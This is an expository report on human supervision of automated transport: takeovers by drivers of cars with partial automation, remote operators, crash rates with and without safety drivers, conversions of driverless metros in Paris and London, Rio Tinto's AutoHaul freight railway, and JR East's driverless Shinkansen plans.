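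A driver can look at the road and still fail to recognise the problem. Bainbridge made the same point about operators who had to write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can detect someone looking at a phone, but not whether a driver facing forwards expects the car to brake by itself.

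### Takeovers on real roads

Recordings of ordinary driving show what people do when no experimenter alerts them. A long-running study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 122 participants over 511,000 miles in cars with partial automation. Researchers extracted 739 takeovers by eight Tesla and eight Cadillac drivers from its data and classified them as normal, braking, accelerating or evasive. Many takeovers on the road are therefore routine, and counting them all as rescues would greatly exaggerate how much the driver adds to safety.

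Wang and Zhou assembled a larger set of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. They removed turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. They also picked out takeovers with signs of danger, such as hard braking or a very small gap, from a pool of 5,781 at more than walking pace, and reviewed 749 by hand. In 43% of these the car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle suddenly cut in.

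Drivers often noticed trouble for themselves. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and whether the driver acted before the assistance switched off depends partly on how each car's system switches off. Drivers were also more likely to take over when their car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests that many were reacting to late braking by the car.

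Danger often increased after the driver took over. The usual measure is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. That can happen even when the driver responds well. If a car is 25 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. If the driver immediately brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the other car keeps a constant speed, the gap will stop closing with about 8 metres to spare. But time to collision will keep falling for about the first second, because the gap initially shrinks by a larger percentage than the closing speed does.

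The recordings show that ordinary drivers intervene in situations that look dangerous, but they cannot provide a catch rate because they begin with a takeover and so leave out every occasion when a driver should have acted and did not. Wang and Zhou also acknowledge that the data do not show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. Some drivers contributed far more recordings than others, and people who volunteer their driving logs may be unusually interested in the technology.

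Interviews give some idea of what the recordings miss. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes 103 interviews with users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Interviewees said that the check for hands on the wheel was easy to get around, and some knowingly misused the system. In another 26 interviews, professional safety drivers said they often steered, braked or took over early because they had learned where the software was likely to fail. That makes them more useful than someone who waits for a fault, but engineers then have a harder time seeing what the software would have done.

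### Watching several vehicles

Remote staff may have to divide their attention among many vehicles. Experiments by Adams and Jerison suggest that people can watch several sources for hours but will miss some signals, and that adding displays does not reliably keep them alert. A remote worker who switches to an unfamiliar vehicle also joins a situation they have not been following, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

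A company can reduce the watching by having staff respond only when a vehicle requests help. The limit then depends on how often requests come and how long each takes. Suppose each vehicle needs help once every 30 minutes, and a worker spends 30 seconds understanding the scene and a minute resolving it. With 10 vehicles, the worker is busy half the time. If requests arrive at random, the average wait before the worker can begin is

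W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

where S is the time per request and ρ is the share of time the worker is busy. This gives 45 seconds for 10 vehicles, 3 minutes for 16 and nearly 7 minutes for 18. Sharing requests among a team would shorten the waits, while a power cut or road closure that stopped many vehicles at once would lengthen them.

Those delays may be tolerable for a car stopped beside roadworks, but a remote worker who responds that slowly could not prevent a collision. A vehicle that shares its worker with several others must therefore be able to stop safely without help. The number of vehicles per worker depends as much on how well the vehicles handle problems alone as on the worker's attention, and it varies between companies.

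### Whether to remove monitors or support them

The research on vigilance can support keeping the supervised period short. If people are poor at catching rare faults, keeping them aboard adds cost and may give the public false confidence. A safety driver was at the wheel when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A company that plans to rely on safety drivers for years might do better to spend the money on a vehicle that can stop itself safely.

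Bainbridge saw the same weaknesses but expected people to remain heavily involved in automated systems, and she wanted better alarms, displays and training for them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that human variability, which engineers often treat as a fault to control, is an asset on which most safety measures depend. The safety drivers who learned to anticipate bad software are an example. Cabrall (2019) offers a framework for improving people's attention while they supervise driving automation.

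Comparing crash rates with and without monitors in the car could help settle the disagreement. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, collected crash reports and mileage from San Francisco's city streets, excluding freeways. Their supervised sample covers about three years to late 2022 and combines data from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox. The driverless miles come from Waymo and Cruise between March 2022 and August 2023, when both still had remote staff monitoring the cars. The ranges in the last column are 95% intervals that allow only for random variation in the number of crashes.

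| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 15–16 |
| Automated, with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 13–19 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 8–24 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 | 39–85 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 | 37–102 |

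If the supervised rate applied equally to both companies, safety drivers would seem to have prevented none, or at most about a third, of the crashes at Waymo and about three quarters at Cruise. But the supervised fleet mixes better and worse software, so neither estimate isolates the safety driver's effect. Cruise's software may have been worse than average even with someone aboard, and Waymo probably removed drivers where its cars were performing best.

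Chen and Shladover note that the driverless cars also did more of their driving at night, when there was less traffic. Uber drivers may have left some crashes unreported, and two other estimates for human ride-hail drivers in the city were much higher, at 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles. The supervised cars were stationary in about half of their crashes, and a safety driver can do little about a car approaching from behind. In 18% of the crashes, the automation had disengaged just beforehand, so a takeover did not always prevent the collision.

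Crash reports don't include the collisions that safety drivers prevent. An earlier analysis by Song and colleagues, which Chen and Shladover review, concluded that 68% of disengagements happened in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. If that is roughly right, safety drivers were preventing many collisions. But the figure depends on a judgement about what the car would have done next, and California's reporting rules were never precise enough for companies to report disengagements consistently.

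A company could get much better evidence by running the same software on the same streets, with safety drivers in a randomly chosen half of the cars. If drivers prevented a quarter of all crashes, reducing the rate from 20 to 15 per million miles, each half of the fleet would need to drive about 11 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 16% of crashes caused injuries, as in the supervised fleet, detecting a one-quarter reduction in injury crashes would take about 69 million miles in each half.

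## Driverless metros, from new lines to converted ones

Researchers still don't know how many crashes a safety driver prevents. Metro engineers have had less need to answer this question for train drivers, because they can keep people and other traffic off the track, which leaves the driver little to watch for. Metro trains have carried passengers with no staff aboard since the 1980s. Most lines that run this way opened without drivers, and few lines that opened with drivers have managed to remove them.

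### Automatic trains that kept their operators

Engineers ran an unstaffed test train in Berlin in 1928, but automatic trains did not carry passengers regularly until the 1950s. Between 1952 and 1956, a prototype in Paris ran a 770-metre shuttle service. The track steered the train, which was controlled through a mat underneath it that touched a guide line between the rails. Passengers often pressed the start button.

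Barcelona fitted an existing line with automatic driving in 1960–61, Tokyo began a trial in 1962, and London equipped a quiet stretch of the Central line in 1964. All three later returned to manual driving, Barcelona in 1970 and the other two in the late 1980s.

London's Victoria line, which opened in September 1968, was the first full-scale metro line built for automatic driving. Coils at the front of the train picked up electrical codes from the running rails. One rail carried safety information continuously, and a valve applied the brakes if the train stopped receiving it. The other carried commands to start, stop or change speed only where needed. The operator closed the doors and pressed two buttons together, and the train drove itself to the next station, waiting at signals and restarting when the way was clear.

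London has since replaced the line's original automatic equipment, but the operator still rides in the cab and does much the same job. Washington's metro trains also still carry operators. The metro had some automatic driving when it opened in 1976. It switched this off after a fatal crash in 2009 and restored it on the Red Line in 2024, according to KSAT's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026).

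### What has to replace the driver

Metros have a large advantage over cars in automation because they run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, with no road traffic to avoid. UITP, the international association of public transport operators and authorities, includes an exclusive right-of-way in its definition of a metro. The driver's other jobs still have to be taken over, mostly by physical equipment.

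Automatic train protection already keeps trains apart on attended lines. Most newer unattended lines use communications-based train control (CBTC), in which each train continually reports its position by radio and receives a limit on how far it can safely go. Older signalling divides the track into fixed sections and detects only whether a section is occupied. With 200-metre sections, the system has to treat the train ahead as if it were at the near end of its section, though it may be almost 200 metres further on. At 15 metres per second, that uncertainty can add 13 seconds to the gap between trains.

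UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* found that 72% of the world's unattended metro length used CBTC, while the other 292 km used different signalling. Of the unattended length opened in the previous decade, 87% used CBTC. A metro therefore doesn't need CBTC to run unattended, but a railway that is replacing its signals anyway can make room for more trains by choosing it.

Platform screen doors replace most of what a driver does at stations, and the train cannot leave until the platform doors and its own doors have closed. In 2018, 77% of stations on unattended lines had platform doors. The main alternative is a system that detects a person or object on the track and stops approaching trains. This system cannot save someone who falls just in front of a train, but a driver usually couldn't either.

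A driverless metro still needs a way to prepare trains for service and get them moving again when they fail. *全自动无人驾驶地铁加速普及*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that trains on Tianjin's Line 8, which opened in November 2026, start up, test themselves, leave the depot, open their doors and reverse at the end of the line without a driver. They also carry obstacle detectors. A driver can sometimes clear a fault by flicking a switch in the cab. On an unattended train, control room staff need to be able to do that remotely, or someone has to walk to the train.

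If a train stops in a tunnel and cannot be moved, passengers need a safe way out. A walkway beside the track lets them leave through the side doors and walk to a station or an emergency exit. Staff also have to cut the power to any live rail and tell passengers that it is safe to leave. Where there is no walkway, the case for keeping a staff member aboard is much stronger.

Metros with barriers and signalling can run unattended using fairly old computing technology, but adding platform doors and walkways to an old railway can be extremely expensive.

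### Lines that opened without drivers

Ville, Rail et Transports' *Le tour du monde des métros automatiques* recounts that Kobe, Japan, opened its automated Port Island line in 1981 and Lille, France, followed in 1983. Some later gradings put Kobe's line at GoA3 rather than GoA4, the unattended grade, so Lille is the safer choice for the first unattended metro. Vancouver's SkyTrain opened in 1985, and Detroit and Miami opened small driverless systems in the same decade.

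London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 with an attendant aboard its self-driving trains. The attendants have since taken on some driving-related work. *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020) reports that they now work from the front control panel at peak times and on the more crowded sections, because growing passenger numbers have increased the risks there.

Early unattended lines mostly used small trains. Paris opened Line 14, a busy main line, without drivers in 1998. By 2018, three quarters of the world's unattended metro length used medium or large trains.

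These lines had no supervised period in passenger service. Their owners could test the trains before opening, and could design straight platforms, tunnels with walkways and trains without cabs. They also had no drivers on the line whose jobs would disappear.

The advantage of starting from scratch is clearest in cities that keep drivers on existing lines while planning new lines without them. Warsaw's two existing lines run at GoA2, with a driver, and the city plans unattended trains only on its new Line M4, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Autonomiczne metro w stolicy dopiero na linii M4*. Los Angeles has a subway under the Santa Monica Mountains with a driver on every train, and KSAT reports that planners now want a second line under the same range, built with platform doors and no drivers. Converting the existing line would be a separate, more difficult project.

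### How Paris converted Lines 1 and 4

Line 1 is the oldest metro line in Paris, and its trains had driven themselves under a driver's supervision since 1972. RATP, which runs the metro, set out to convert the line to unattended running without closing it. Crews worked at night, and service ended at 10:30 p.m. to give them more time.

RATP's *Metro line 1* dates the first trial of an automated train to 8 July 2011. RATP then put eight automated trains into service alongside those with drivers, and completed the conversion on 16 February 2013. UITP dates the conversion to 2012, but RATP did the work and gives an exact date. UITP also records a conversion in Nuremberg in 2009.

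RATP had to run trains with and without drivers on the same line while it built up the automated fleet. Drivers had to stop accurately at the new platform doors, and controllers had to manage both kinds of train. Mixed running avoids a long closure, but the railway has to pay for drivers and most of the new equipment at the same time.

Much of the work of converting Line 4 came before the first unattended train ran. The line is 14 km long and carries about 700,000 passengers a day.

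| Date | What happened on Line 4 |
|---|---|
| 2013 | RATP and the regional transport authority decide to convert the line |
| 2015 | Siemens wins the signalling contract |
| 2016 | Main works begin |
| 2020 | A new control centre takes over the line |
| 2022 | Moving trains begin testing the automatic system |
| September 2022 | Four unattended trains enter service |
| May 2023 | Evening and weekend services become fully automatic |
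| December 2023 | The last driver-operated train runs |

The first unattended trains ran in September 2022, according to Railway Gazette. Some accounts say September 2023, but by then the line had already been running without drivers on evenings and weekends for about four months.

RATP therefore ran attended and unattended trains together for about 15 months at the end of a ten-year project. Preparation included raising and strengthening platforms and installing more than five kilometres of platform doors at 29 stations, according to RATP Dev, the group's international arm. The project cost about €480 million, or €34 million per kilometre, and the regional transport authority paid for it.

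Jean Castex, then RATP's chief executive, said Line 4 was harder to convert than Line 1. It had 52 trains of three types, and the control system had to adjust its commands for each type. Twenty of the trains were new, and 11 were MP05s, the automated model RATP had bought for Line 1. The company could therefore convert Line 4 without replacing its whole fleet.

Line 13 is the next to be converted. The regional authority decided in 2022 to automate it, and Siemens has won the contract to equip 66 trains and renew the control centre. The line splits into two branches, so a late train on one can disrupt the other. Its trains run on steel wheels, unlike the rubber-tyred trains on Lines 1 and 4.

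In early 2024 RATP planned full automation for 2032, but Railway Gazette later reported that Siemens expected the system to go live between late 2032 and 2035. Paris ZigZag's *Métro : l'une des lignes les plus fréquentées du réseau sera bientôt automatisée* gives 2035. The first new trains should arrive in mid-2027, according to *L'atelier de maintenance de Châtillon innove pour s'adapter à l'arrivée du métro* (Andreau, 2026). They will initially run with drivers aboard.

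### Why the waits are so long

Measured by the supervised period, Line 1 took about 40 years. Several comparable waits have not ended.

| Line | Automatic running with staff aboard began | Routine unattended service began | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, Victoria line | 1968 | Not yet | 58 years so far |
| Paris, Line 1 | 1972 | 2011–13 | About 40 years |
| Washington, Red Line | 1976 | Not yet; 2033 at the earliest | 50 years so far, including about 15 of manual driving |
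| London, Docklands | 1987 | Not yet | 39 years so far |

Technology explains only the early part of these waits. When RATP tried its first automated train on Line 1, it had been running Line 14 in the same city without drivers for nearly 13 years and had staff who knew how to operate such a system.

The long life of railway equipment best explains the rest of the delay. Removing drivers may require new trains, signals and platform doors, and an owner that has recently bought trains and signals has little reason to scrap them.

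Suppose a line's trains and signals cost £800 million to replace and last 40 years. Platform doors and other equipment for unattended running would add £250 million, and removing drivers would save £20 million a year. If the trains and signals are worn out, the owner has to spend the £800 million anyway, so the savings only need to cover the extra £250 million, which takes 12.5 years, ignoring interest. If the trains and signals are only 20 years old, replacing them early also wastes half their useful life, worth about £400 million. Conversion then costs £650 million, which takes 32.5 years to recover.

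UITP made the same argument in 2018. It expected more conversions because more than 140 metro lines had opened in the 1970s and 1980s and were approaching major replacement. In Paris, Castex proposed automating Lines 7 and 8 partly because of the age of their trains.

If an owner doesn't convert a line when its equipment is renewed, conversion can be delayed by decades. Renewal doesn't guarantee conversion, though. London kept operators on the Victoria line even when it replaced the line's automatic driving system. An owner may also be able to convert some existing trains if they already suit unattended running, as on Line 4.

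Washington hopes to combine automation with other safety improvements. In April 2026 the metro's board backed a nearly $1 billion plan to upgrade the Red Line, including barriers to keep passengers off the track. KSAT reports that trains could run without anyone in the cab from 2033 at the earliest. The project still faces financial and technical problems.

### London's case against conversion

In July 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said the government should make driverless trains a condition of funding Transport for London (TfL). London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* quotes him telling reporters, "Let's not be the prisoners of the unions any more." TfL had lost most of its fare income during the pandemic and needed government money.

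A TfL business case dated August 2020 reached the drivers' union Aslef that October. TfL had prepared it as part of the accountancy firm KPMG's review of its finances, according to BBC's *Driverless trains 'poor value' says leaked TfL study*. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reports that converting the whole Underground to GoA4 would need over £7 billion of capital. The net cost would be £5.6 billion after extra revenue and lower running costs, so conversion would recover only about a fifth of the initial spending. Converting any individual line would also fail to cover its costs over the life of the equipment.

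London's deep lines are difficult to convert, starting with their tunnels, which are narrow single-track tubes without walkways, often with long distances between stations. Many platforms are curved, with wide gaps between the platform and the train. By contrast, Paris Line 1 has shallow two-track tunnels, short distances between stations and mostly straight platforms. Hawkins says the Line 1 conversion reportedly pays for itself in 15 years.

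TfL concluded that London trains would still need an attendant to answer passengers' questions and handle problems. The attendant would need less training than a driver, but employing one on every train would cancel most of the savings in staff costs, and London would still have to pay for most of the equipment an unattended railway needs.

Removing attendants as well could require much more construction. Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, told a meeting that the deep lines would need walkways and emergency access points, and therefore wider tunnels (Talora, *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall*). Andy Byford, then head of TfL, told the same meeting that the Elizabeth line already had what it needed for driverless trains. But its trains continue onto ordinary main lines, where they would need drivers.

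Platform doors would cause trouble even on some easier sections. Several Underground lines share platforms with other types of train, whose doors may stop in different places. TfL assumed that these sections would keep conventional automatic driving, so staff would have to get on and off where driverless operation began or ended. Trains would also wait longer in stations while moving platforms filled the gaps and the equipment checked that they had withdrawn. But TfL expected trains to recover faster from disruption and staff to make fewer mistakes.

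The business case varied by line. The Waterloo & City line, which has only four platforms and five trains, would still lose money but offered high non-financial benefits. The Victoria line had a stronger case than the Piccadilly because it has few trains and platforms for the number of people it carries. The shallow lines, which share a lot of track, had a very poor case.

Timing made a large difference to the case for conversion. The case was stronger on lines such as the Central and Bakerloo, where TfL would need to replace trains and other equipment anyway. Retrofitting existing trains would cost more, bring greater risks and leave fewer years to recover the money. TfL assumed that the Piccadilly could convert in 2032, the Bakerloo in 2036 and the Central in 2040, as their new trains and signals arrived.

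Reports differ on how favourably the document judged conversion during an upgrade. Transport Network says that driverless trains offered reasonable value as part of a wider line upgrade. The BBC says that automatic trains offered reasonable value if a driver or attendant still worked the doors, but that fully automatic driving and doors were poor value. Hawkins's summary falls between the two, reporting some benefit from adding driverless operation during an upgrade. The document clearly favours conversion at renewal over conversion in mid-life, but that does not mean unattended running is worth its cost.

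TfL could get much of the benefit while keeping its drivers. Platform doors and level boarding would make the railway safer and help passengers who use wheelchairs, with or without drivers. Crediting those gains to driverless operation would overstate its benefits. The same caution applies to Paris, where Line 4 got platform doors and new signalling at the same time as it became driverless.

The government kept pressing the idea, and its funding settlement required a study of driverless trains on the Piccadilly and Waterloo & City lines, according to Time Out's *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London* (2024). Byford told the London Assembly in 2022 that spending much time or money on it would be a waste. He also said that counterparts in Paris had told a visiting TfL team that they could not have justified the kind of retrofit proposed for London.

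In November 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, said work on driverless Underground trains should go no further. He said conversion would cost billions of pounds per line and would be most practical alongside new trains, signals and platform doors, according to The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground*. CiTTi Magazine's *TfL's driverless train plans shelved* reports that the Department for Transport had led the study, with technical help from TfL.

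The two estimates probably cover different costs. The 2020 figure of £7 billion averages about £640 million for each of the Underground's 11 lines, well short of "billions". Aslef described it as additional to the cost of upgrading the lines, while the later figure may include the new trains and signals. Comparing London with Paris requires knowing which costs each total includes.

London has not completely ruled out driverless Tube trains. The new Piccadilly line trains are designed so that TfL could convert them later, but they would still need suitable platforms, signals and escape routes, which are the most expensive parts of converting a deep-tunnel line.

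### What unions can change

Drivers' unions have opposed unattended trains for decades, partly to protect jobs and partly for safety. According to the BBC's *No driverless Tubes, London mayor says*, Aslef promised in 2014 to "go to war" over plans for the Underground. In 2020 the union called driverless Tube trains a "politically-driven fantasy". John Samuelsen, president of the American Transport Workers Union, said unions had fought off automation in New York and elsewhere. He warned that passengers on an unstaffed train might have to evacuate themselves onto a track with a live rail.

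Samuelsen's evacuation argument matches one of TfL's reasons for keeping staff aboard. It applies to narrow tunnels without walkways and reliable remote power control, but much less to lines that have both. The argument about jobs depends on whether displaced drivers have other work to go to.

By winning an agreement that every train must carry an attendant, a union can keep operators on trains without stopping a project outright. The railway then loses much of its financial reason to convert. Such an agreement could preserve attended operation long after the equipment was ready, even if the union accepted automatic driving.

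In London, however, the cost estimates were enough to discourage conversion even without a strike. Aslef used TfL's own figures to argue against conversion, so it is hard to say how successful its opposition would have been against a profitable plan.

Converting lines was easier in Paris because other metro lines still needed drivers and the changeover on each line was gradual. Castex gave difficulty in recruiting drivers as a reason to automate Lines 7 and 8. A city short of drivers can move them from a converted line to other lines, whereas a railway with only one line has fewer places to move them.

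### How far unattended metros have spread

At the end of 2018, UITP counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities. They covered 1,026 km, or 7% of the world's metro length. The first 500 km took 29 years to build and the next 500 km took eight, according to Ville, Rail et Transports' *L'accélération planétaire des métros automatiques* (2021).

Published totals for the length of automated metro lines in 2023 conflict. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives 1,686 km, or 9% of metro length, from a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) gives 2,279 km, or 11%, in 60 cities at the end of that year.

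The lower figure, 1,686 km, may come from an earlier count. If it was 9% of the world's metros, the total network was about 18,700 km long, which is closer to UITP's total for the end of 2021 (18,447 km) than for the end of 2023 (20,453 km). The later publication also states its date and its definition of a metro, so 2,279 km is the better figure for 2023.

New construction accounts for most of this growth. In 2018, UITP expected conversions, all in Europe, to contribute only about 7% of future growth. Its list of confirmed conversions included Paris Line 4, which has since been converted, and London's Docklands railway, which still carried attendants in 2024.

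China now has almost as much track graded for unattended operation (GoA4) as UITP counted in the whole world at the end of 2023. It had 1,925 km of GoA4 line by the end of June 2026, according to figures from the country's urban rail association reported by IT之家. Including lines at lower automated grades, China had 71 automated lines in 25 cities. Automated lines made up 45% of the urban rail length that opened in the first half of 2026, so even in China most new track still opened without full automation.

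These lengths do not show exactly how many trains run with no staff aboard. UITP's 2018 count included lines designed to run without staff, but an operating company may still put an attendant on such a train, as on the Docklands railway.

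## Freight and main-line railways

Outside metros and small shuttle systems, almost all trains still have a driver. The driving equipment is much the same everywhere, but a main line may cross hundreds of kilometres of countryside, where people, animals and road vehicles can get onto the track.

### Why open track is harder

Automatic train protection cannot detect a lorry stuck on a level crossing or cattle on the line. Platform doors do not protect the track between stations, and fences must have gaps where roads cross. In *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety*, Hughes (2022), a signalling engineer at the mining company Rio Tinto, counted 244 collisions and 5,843 near misses at Australian level crossings over five years.

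Drivers usually try to prevent these collisions but rarely succeed, according to Hughes. A heavy train takes too long to stop, but a driver can still sound the horn, brake to soften the impact and call for help. If an unattended train hits a car at a remote crossing and stays on the rails, the company may not find out straight away.

On most main lines, passenger and freight trains from several companies share the track, sometimes with different signalling systems. The track owner and the train companies each gain little from installing automatic equipment until the other has done so. A train that continues beyond the equipped section needs a driver for the rest of its journey, as London's Elizabeth line trains would.

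Long distances make breakdowns harder to deal with. A driver can climb down and look for the fault, though walking the length of a 2.5 km freight train and back takes about an hour. If nobody is aboard, a repair crew may first have to drive for hours to reach the train.

A railway with one owner and little contact with the public avoids many of these problems. The Muskingum Electric Railroad in Ohio, which ran from 1968 to 2002, carried coal from a mine to a power station entirely on the power company's land. Robertson's *Electrified Railway Operates Unit-Coal Trains Automatically* describes a General Electric system that controlled loading, unloading and every train movement in between. The railway moved at least 90,000 tons a week. A reference article, *Muskingum Electric Railroad*, claims that the automation was inconsistent and that people often drove the trains in later years, but cites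 no source. The railway closed when the mine ran out of coal worth digging.

### How Rio Tinto removed its drivers

The main completed conversion of a long-distance railway to autonomous operation is AutoHaul, Rio Tinto's system for carrying iron ore across the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. The network has 1,700 km of track linking 16 mines to four port terminals. Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues, in *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, describe a typical train as 2.5 km long, with 240 wagons and a total weight of 28,000 tonnes. Controllers watch the trains from Perth, 1,500 km away.

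Rio Tinto announced the programme in 2008, shelved it during the recession and restarted it in 2012, as Sneider recounts. The company then expected to spend US$518 million and introduce driverless trains after two years. Testing began in 2014 and dragged on, and software problems in early 2016 caused another delay, according to Fox Business' *Rio Tinto Steams Ahead With First Driverless Ore Train*.

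Rio Tinto began running trains automatically in the first quarter of 2017, with a driver aboard to monitor them. On 2 October it announced that a train had completed a run of about 100 km with nobody aboard. Railway Gazette reported that the rail safety regulator supervised the run. According to Rio Tinto (2018), by the end of March 2018 trains were covering about 65% of their distance automatically and had run more than 3 million km in this way.

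The regulator approved unattended operation in May 2018. On 10 July a loaded train travelled 280 km to port without a driver, and Rio Tinto extended unattended running in stages until it completed the deployment in December. The supervised period therefore lasted about one and a half to two years, depending on when during those months unattended running became routine. That was more than four years after the first tests and ten years after the announcement.

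The supervised period was far shorter than on Paris Line 1, probably because Rio Tinto introduced automatic driving to remove the drivers, whereas Paris used it for decades to help them. Rio Tinto had also done several years of testing before the supervised period began.

Distance alone would not have proved the trains safe. By the 3/r rule, even 3 million km without a particular kind of accident would rule out only rates above one per million km, and drivers had been aboard for almost all of that distance. Rio Tinto also had to satisfy independent safety assessors in France, Italy, England and Australia. In National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, the project's principal engineer, Lido Costa, calls the regulator's approval "one of the biggest challenges". The company took the regulator's staff on test runs early in development.

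Rio Tinto had unusual advantages. It controlled the mines, track and trains, so it could equip a whole fleet without negotiating with other railway companies. Its trains carried ore, so there were no passengers to evacuate. It had also bought driverless trucks for its mines and already had a remote control centre in Perth.

Drivers were also expensive to keep on these trains. A return trip averages about 800 km and takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading, so each train needed several drivers. Rio Tinto said automation eliminated almost 1.5 million km a year of road travel to take drivers to and from trains mid-journey. Unattended trains also don't have to stop for shift changes.

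The Western Australian Government's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul* puts the cost of the finished system at $940 million. If that figure is in Australian dollars, it is roughly double the 2012 estimate, converted at the exchange rate of the time.

AutoHaul removed drivers from routine journeys on Rio Tinto's railway. Costa said the company intended for nobody to lose their job. Some drivers in an ageing workforce left, and Rio Tinto kept enough of the others for shunting and recovering broken-down trains, which still require drivers.

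### Protecting the crossings

The network had 42 public level crossings, though Hughes counted 47 in AutoHaul territory in 2022. Each has a laser scanner that checks for objects between the barriers, cameras that controllers can view from Perth, and street lights that come on when the crossing operates or something blocks it. The signalling system can stop the train if the scanner detects an obstruction. Another 61 private crossings serve farms and maintenance crews. Hughes lists such crossings as gated.

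The scanners are beside the road because a loaded train needs more than 700 metres to stop. At 60 km/h, it covers 700 metres in 42 seconds. A scanner can report a stalled lorry while the train is still several kilometres away, whereas a driver or a camera on the locomotive may not see the lorry until much later.

But if a car drives onto the crossing when the train is 350 metres away, the train will hit it at about 42 km/h, even with immediate braking at a steady rate. Hughes acknowledges that the system cannot prevent a collision when a vehicle enters the crossing just as the train does.

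The scanner must also ignore harmless objects. Hughes lists wildlife, vegetation, dust, direct sun, reflective barriers and trains on the next track among the difficulties. A scanner that reacts to all of them will stop trains unnecessarily, but making it less sensitive could make it miss a car.

By 2022 AutoHaul had covered more than 30 million km, and Hughes said the company had been fortunate not to have truly needed the scanners, although they had intervened. One train stopped about 55 metres short of a crossing after a truck stayed there too long, and another braked automatically when a vehicle drove around the barriers. In a separate incident, the system detected failed warning lights at a crossing and stopped a train before it got there.

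These devices protect only the places where Rio Tinto expects people to cross. Between crossings, AutoHaul has relied on the Pilbara having few people. The trains can detect that they have hit something, but detecting a person in time to brake is much harder. ONRSR, the Australian rail safety regulator, reports that Rio Tinto began studying cameras that could distinguish people from animals and other objects on the track. The company was also developing track transponders to make trains sound their horns and flash their lights before reaching maintenance crews, as a driver would.

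### AutoHaul's accidents

News reports describe at least four derailments involving AutoHaul trains by mid-2024, with no reported injuries. In September 2022, 20 wagons at the rear of a train derailed on the line to the Gudai-Darri mine (Mining Monthly, *Australian Transport Safety Bureau*). About 30 wagons derailed near the port of Dampier in June 2023 (*Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed*). The regulator initially indicated that the onboard safety systems had worked properly (Trains, *Investigation begins after autonomous ore train derails in Australia*). An empty train derailed in February 2024 (Engineering News, *Empty Rio Tinto iron ore train derails in Western Australia*).

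On 13 May 2024, a train sent to recover a broken-down ore train hit it, damaging 22 wagons and three locomotives. Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* reports that an autonomous train struck stationary wagons. However, Rio Tinto keeps human drivers for recovery work, so it is unclear whether a person was driving the recovery train. The regulator told the Australian broadcaster ABC that it was focusing on how the signalling operated and whether trains had complied with it, Mining Magazine reported.

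Rio Tinto said that nobody was nearby. According to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*, the Mining and Energy Union said that five people were working on stationary equipment further down the line and accused the company of playing down the risk. The national accident investigation bureau decided not to investigate, but the regulator's inquiry was still open when Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* was published.

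If AutoHaul trains continued to cover about 7 million km a year after 2022, they had at least one derailment for roughly every 11 million km. That figure doesn't show whether removing drivers made the railway more dangerous. Rio Tinto's rivals BHP and Fortescue have also had derailments in the region, but comparing their rates with AutoHaul's would require knowing how far their trains travelled. Drivers may also be unable to prevent derailments caused by a broken rail or a damaged wheel.

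Trains with drivers have had serious accidents there too. In November 2018 a loaded BHP train ran away, and the company deliberately derailed it, destroying two locomotives and 245 wagons. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022) lists unclear communication of a safety-critical action to drivers among the causes.

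### Japan's high-speed lines

Japan's Shinkansen trains travel long distances on dedicated tracks without level crossings, so they avoid many of the hazards of open track. JR East, one of the country's main railway companies, has chosen the Joetsu Shinkansen between Tokyo and Niigata for its first driverless high-speed service. JR East (2024) set out these steps, using Japanese fiscal years, which begin in April:

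| Target | Section | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2028 | Nagaoka to Niigata depot, 60.8 km | Passenger and empty trains drive themselves under a driver's supervision (GoA2) |
| Fiscal 2029 | Niigata station to its depot, 5.1 km | Empty trains run with no staff aboard (GoA4) |
| Mid-2030s | Tokyo to Nagaoka | Trains drive themselves under a driver's supervision (GoA2) |
| After that step, also targeted for the mid-2030s | Tokyo to Niigata | Passenger trains run without a driver but with an attendant (GoA3), and empty trains run with no staff aboard |

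Starting with empty trains on a short section lets JR East test unattended running without passengers to evacuate. Its passenger trains would still have staff on board even after the last step. JR East describes the mid-2030s steps as plans in its English announcement, but in the Japanese version it calls them aims it is still studying.

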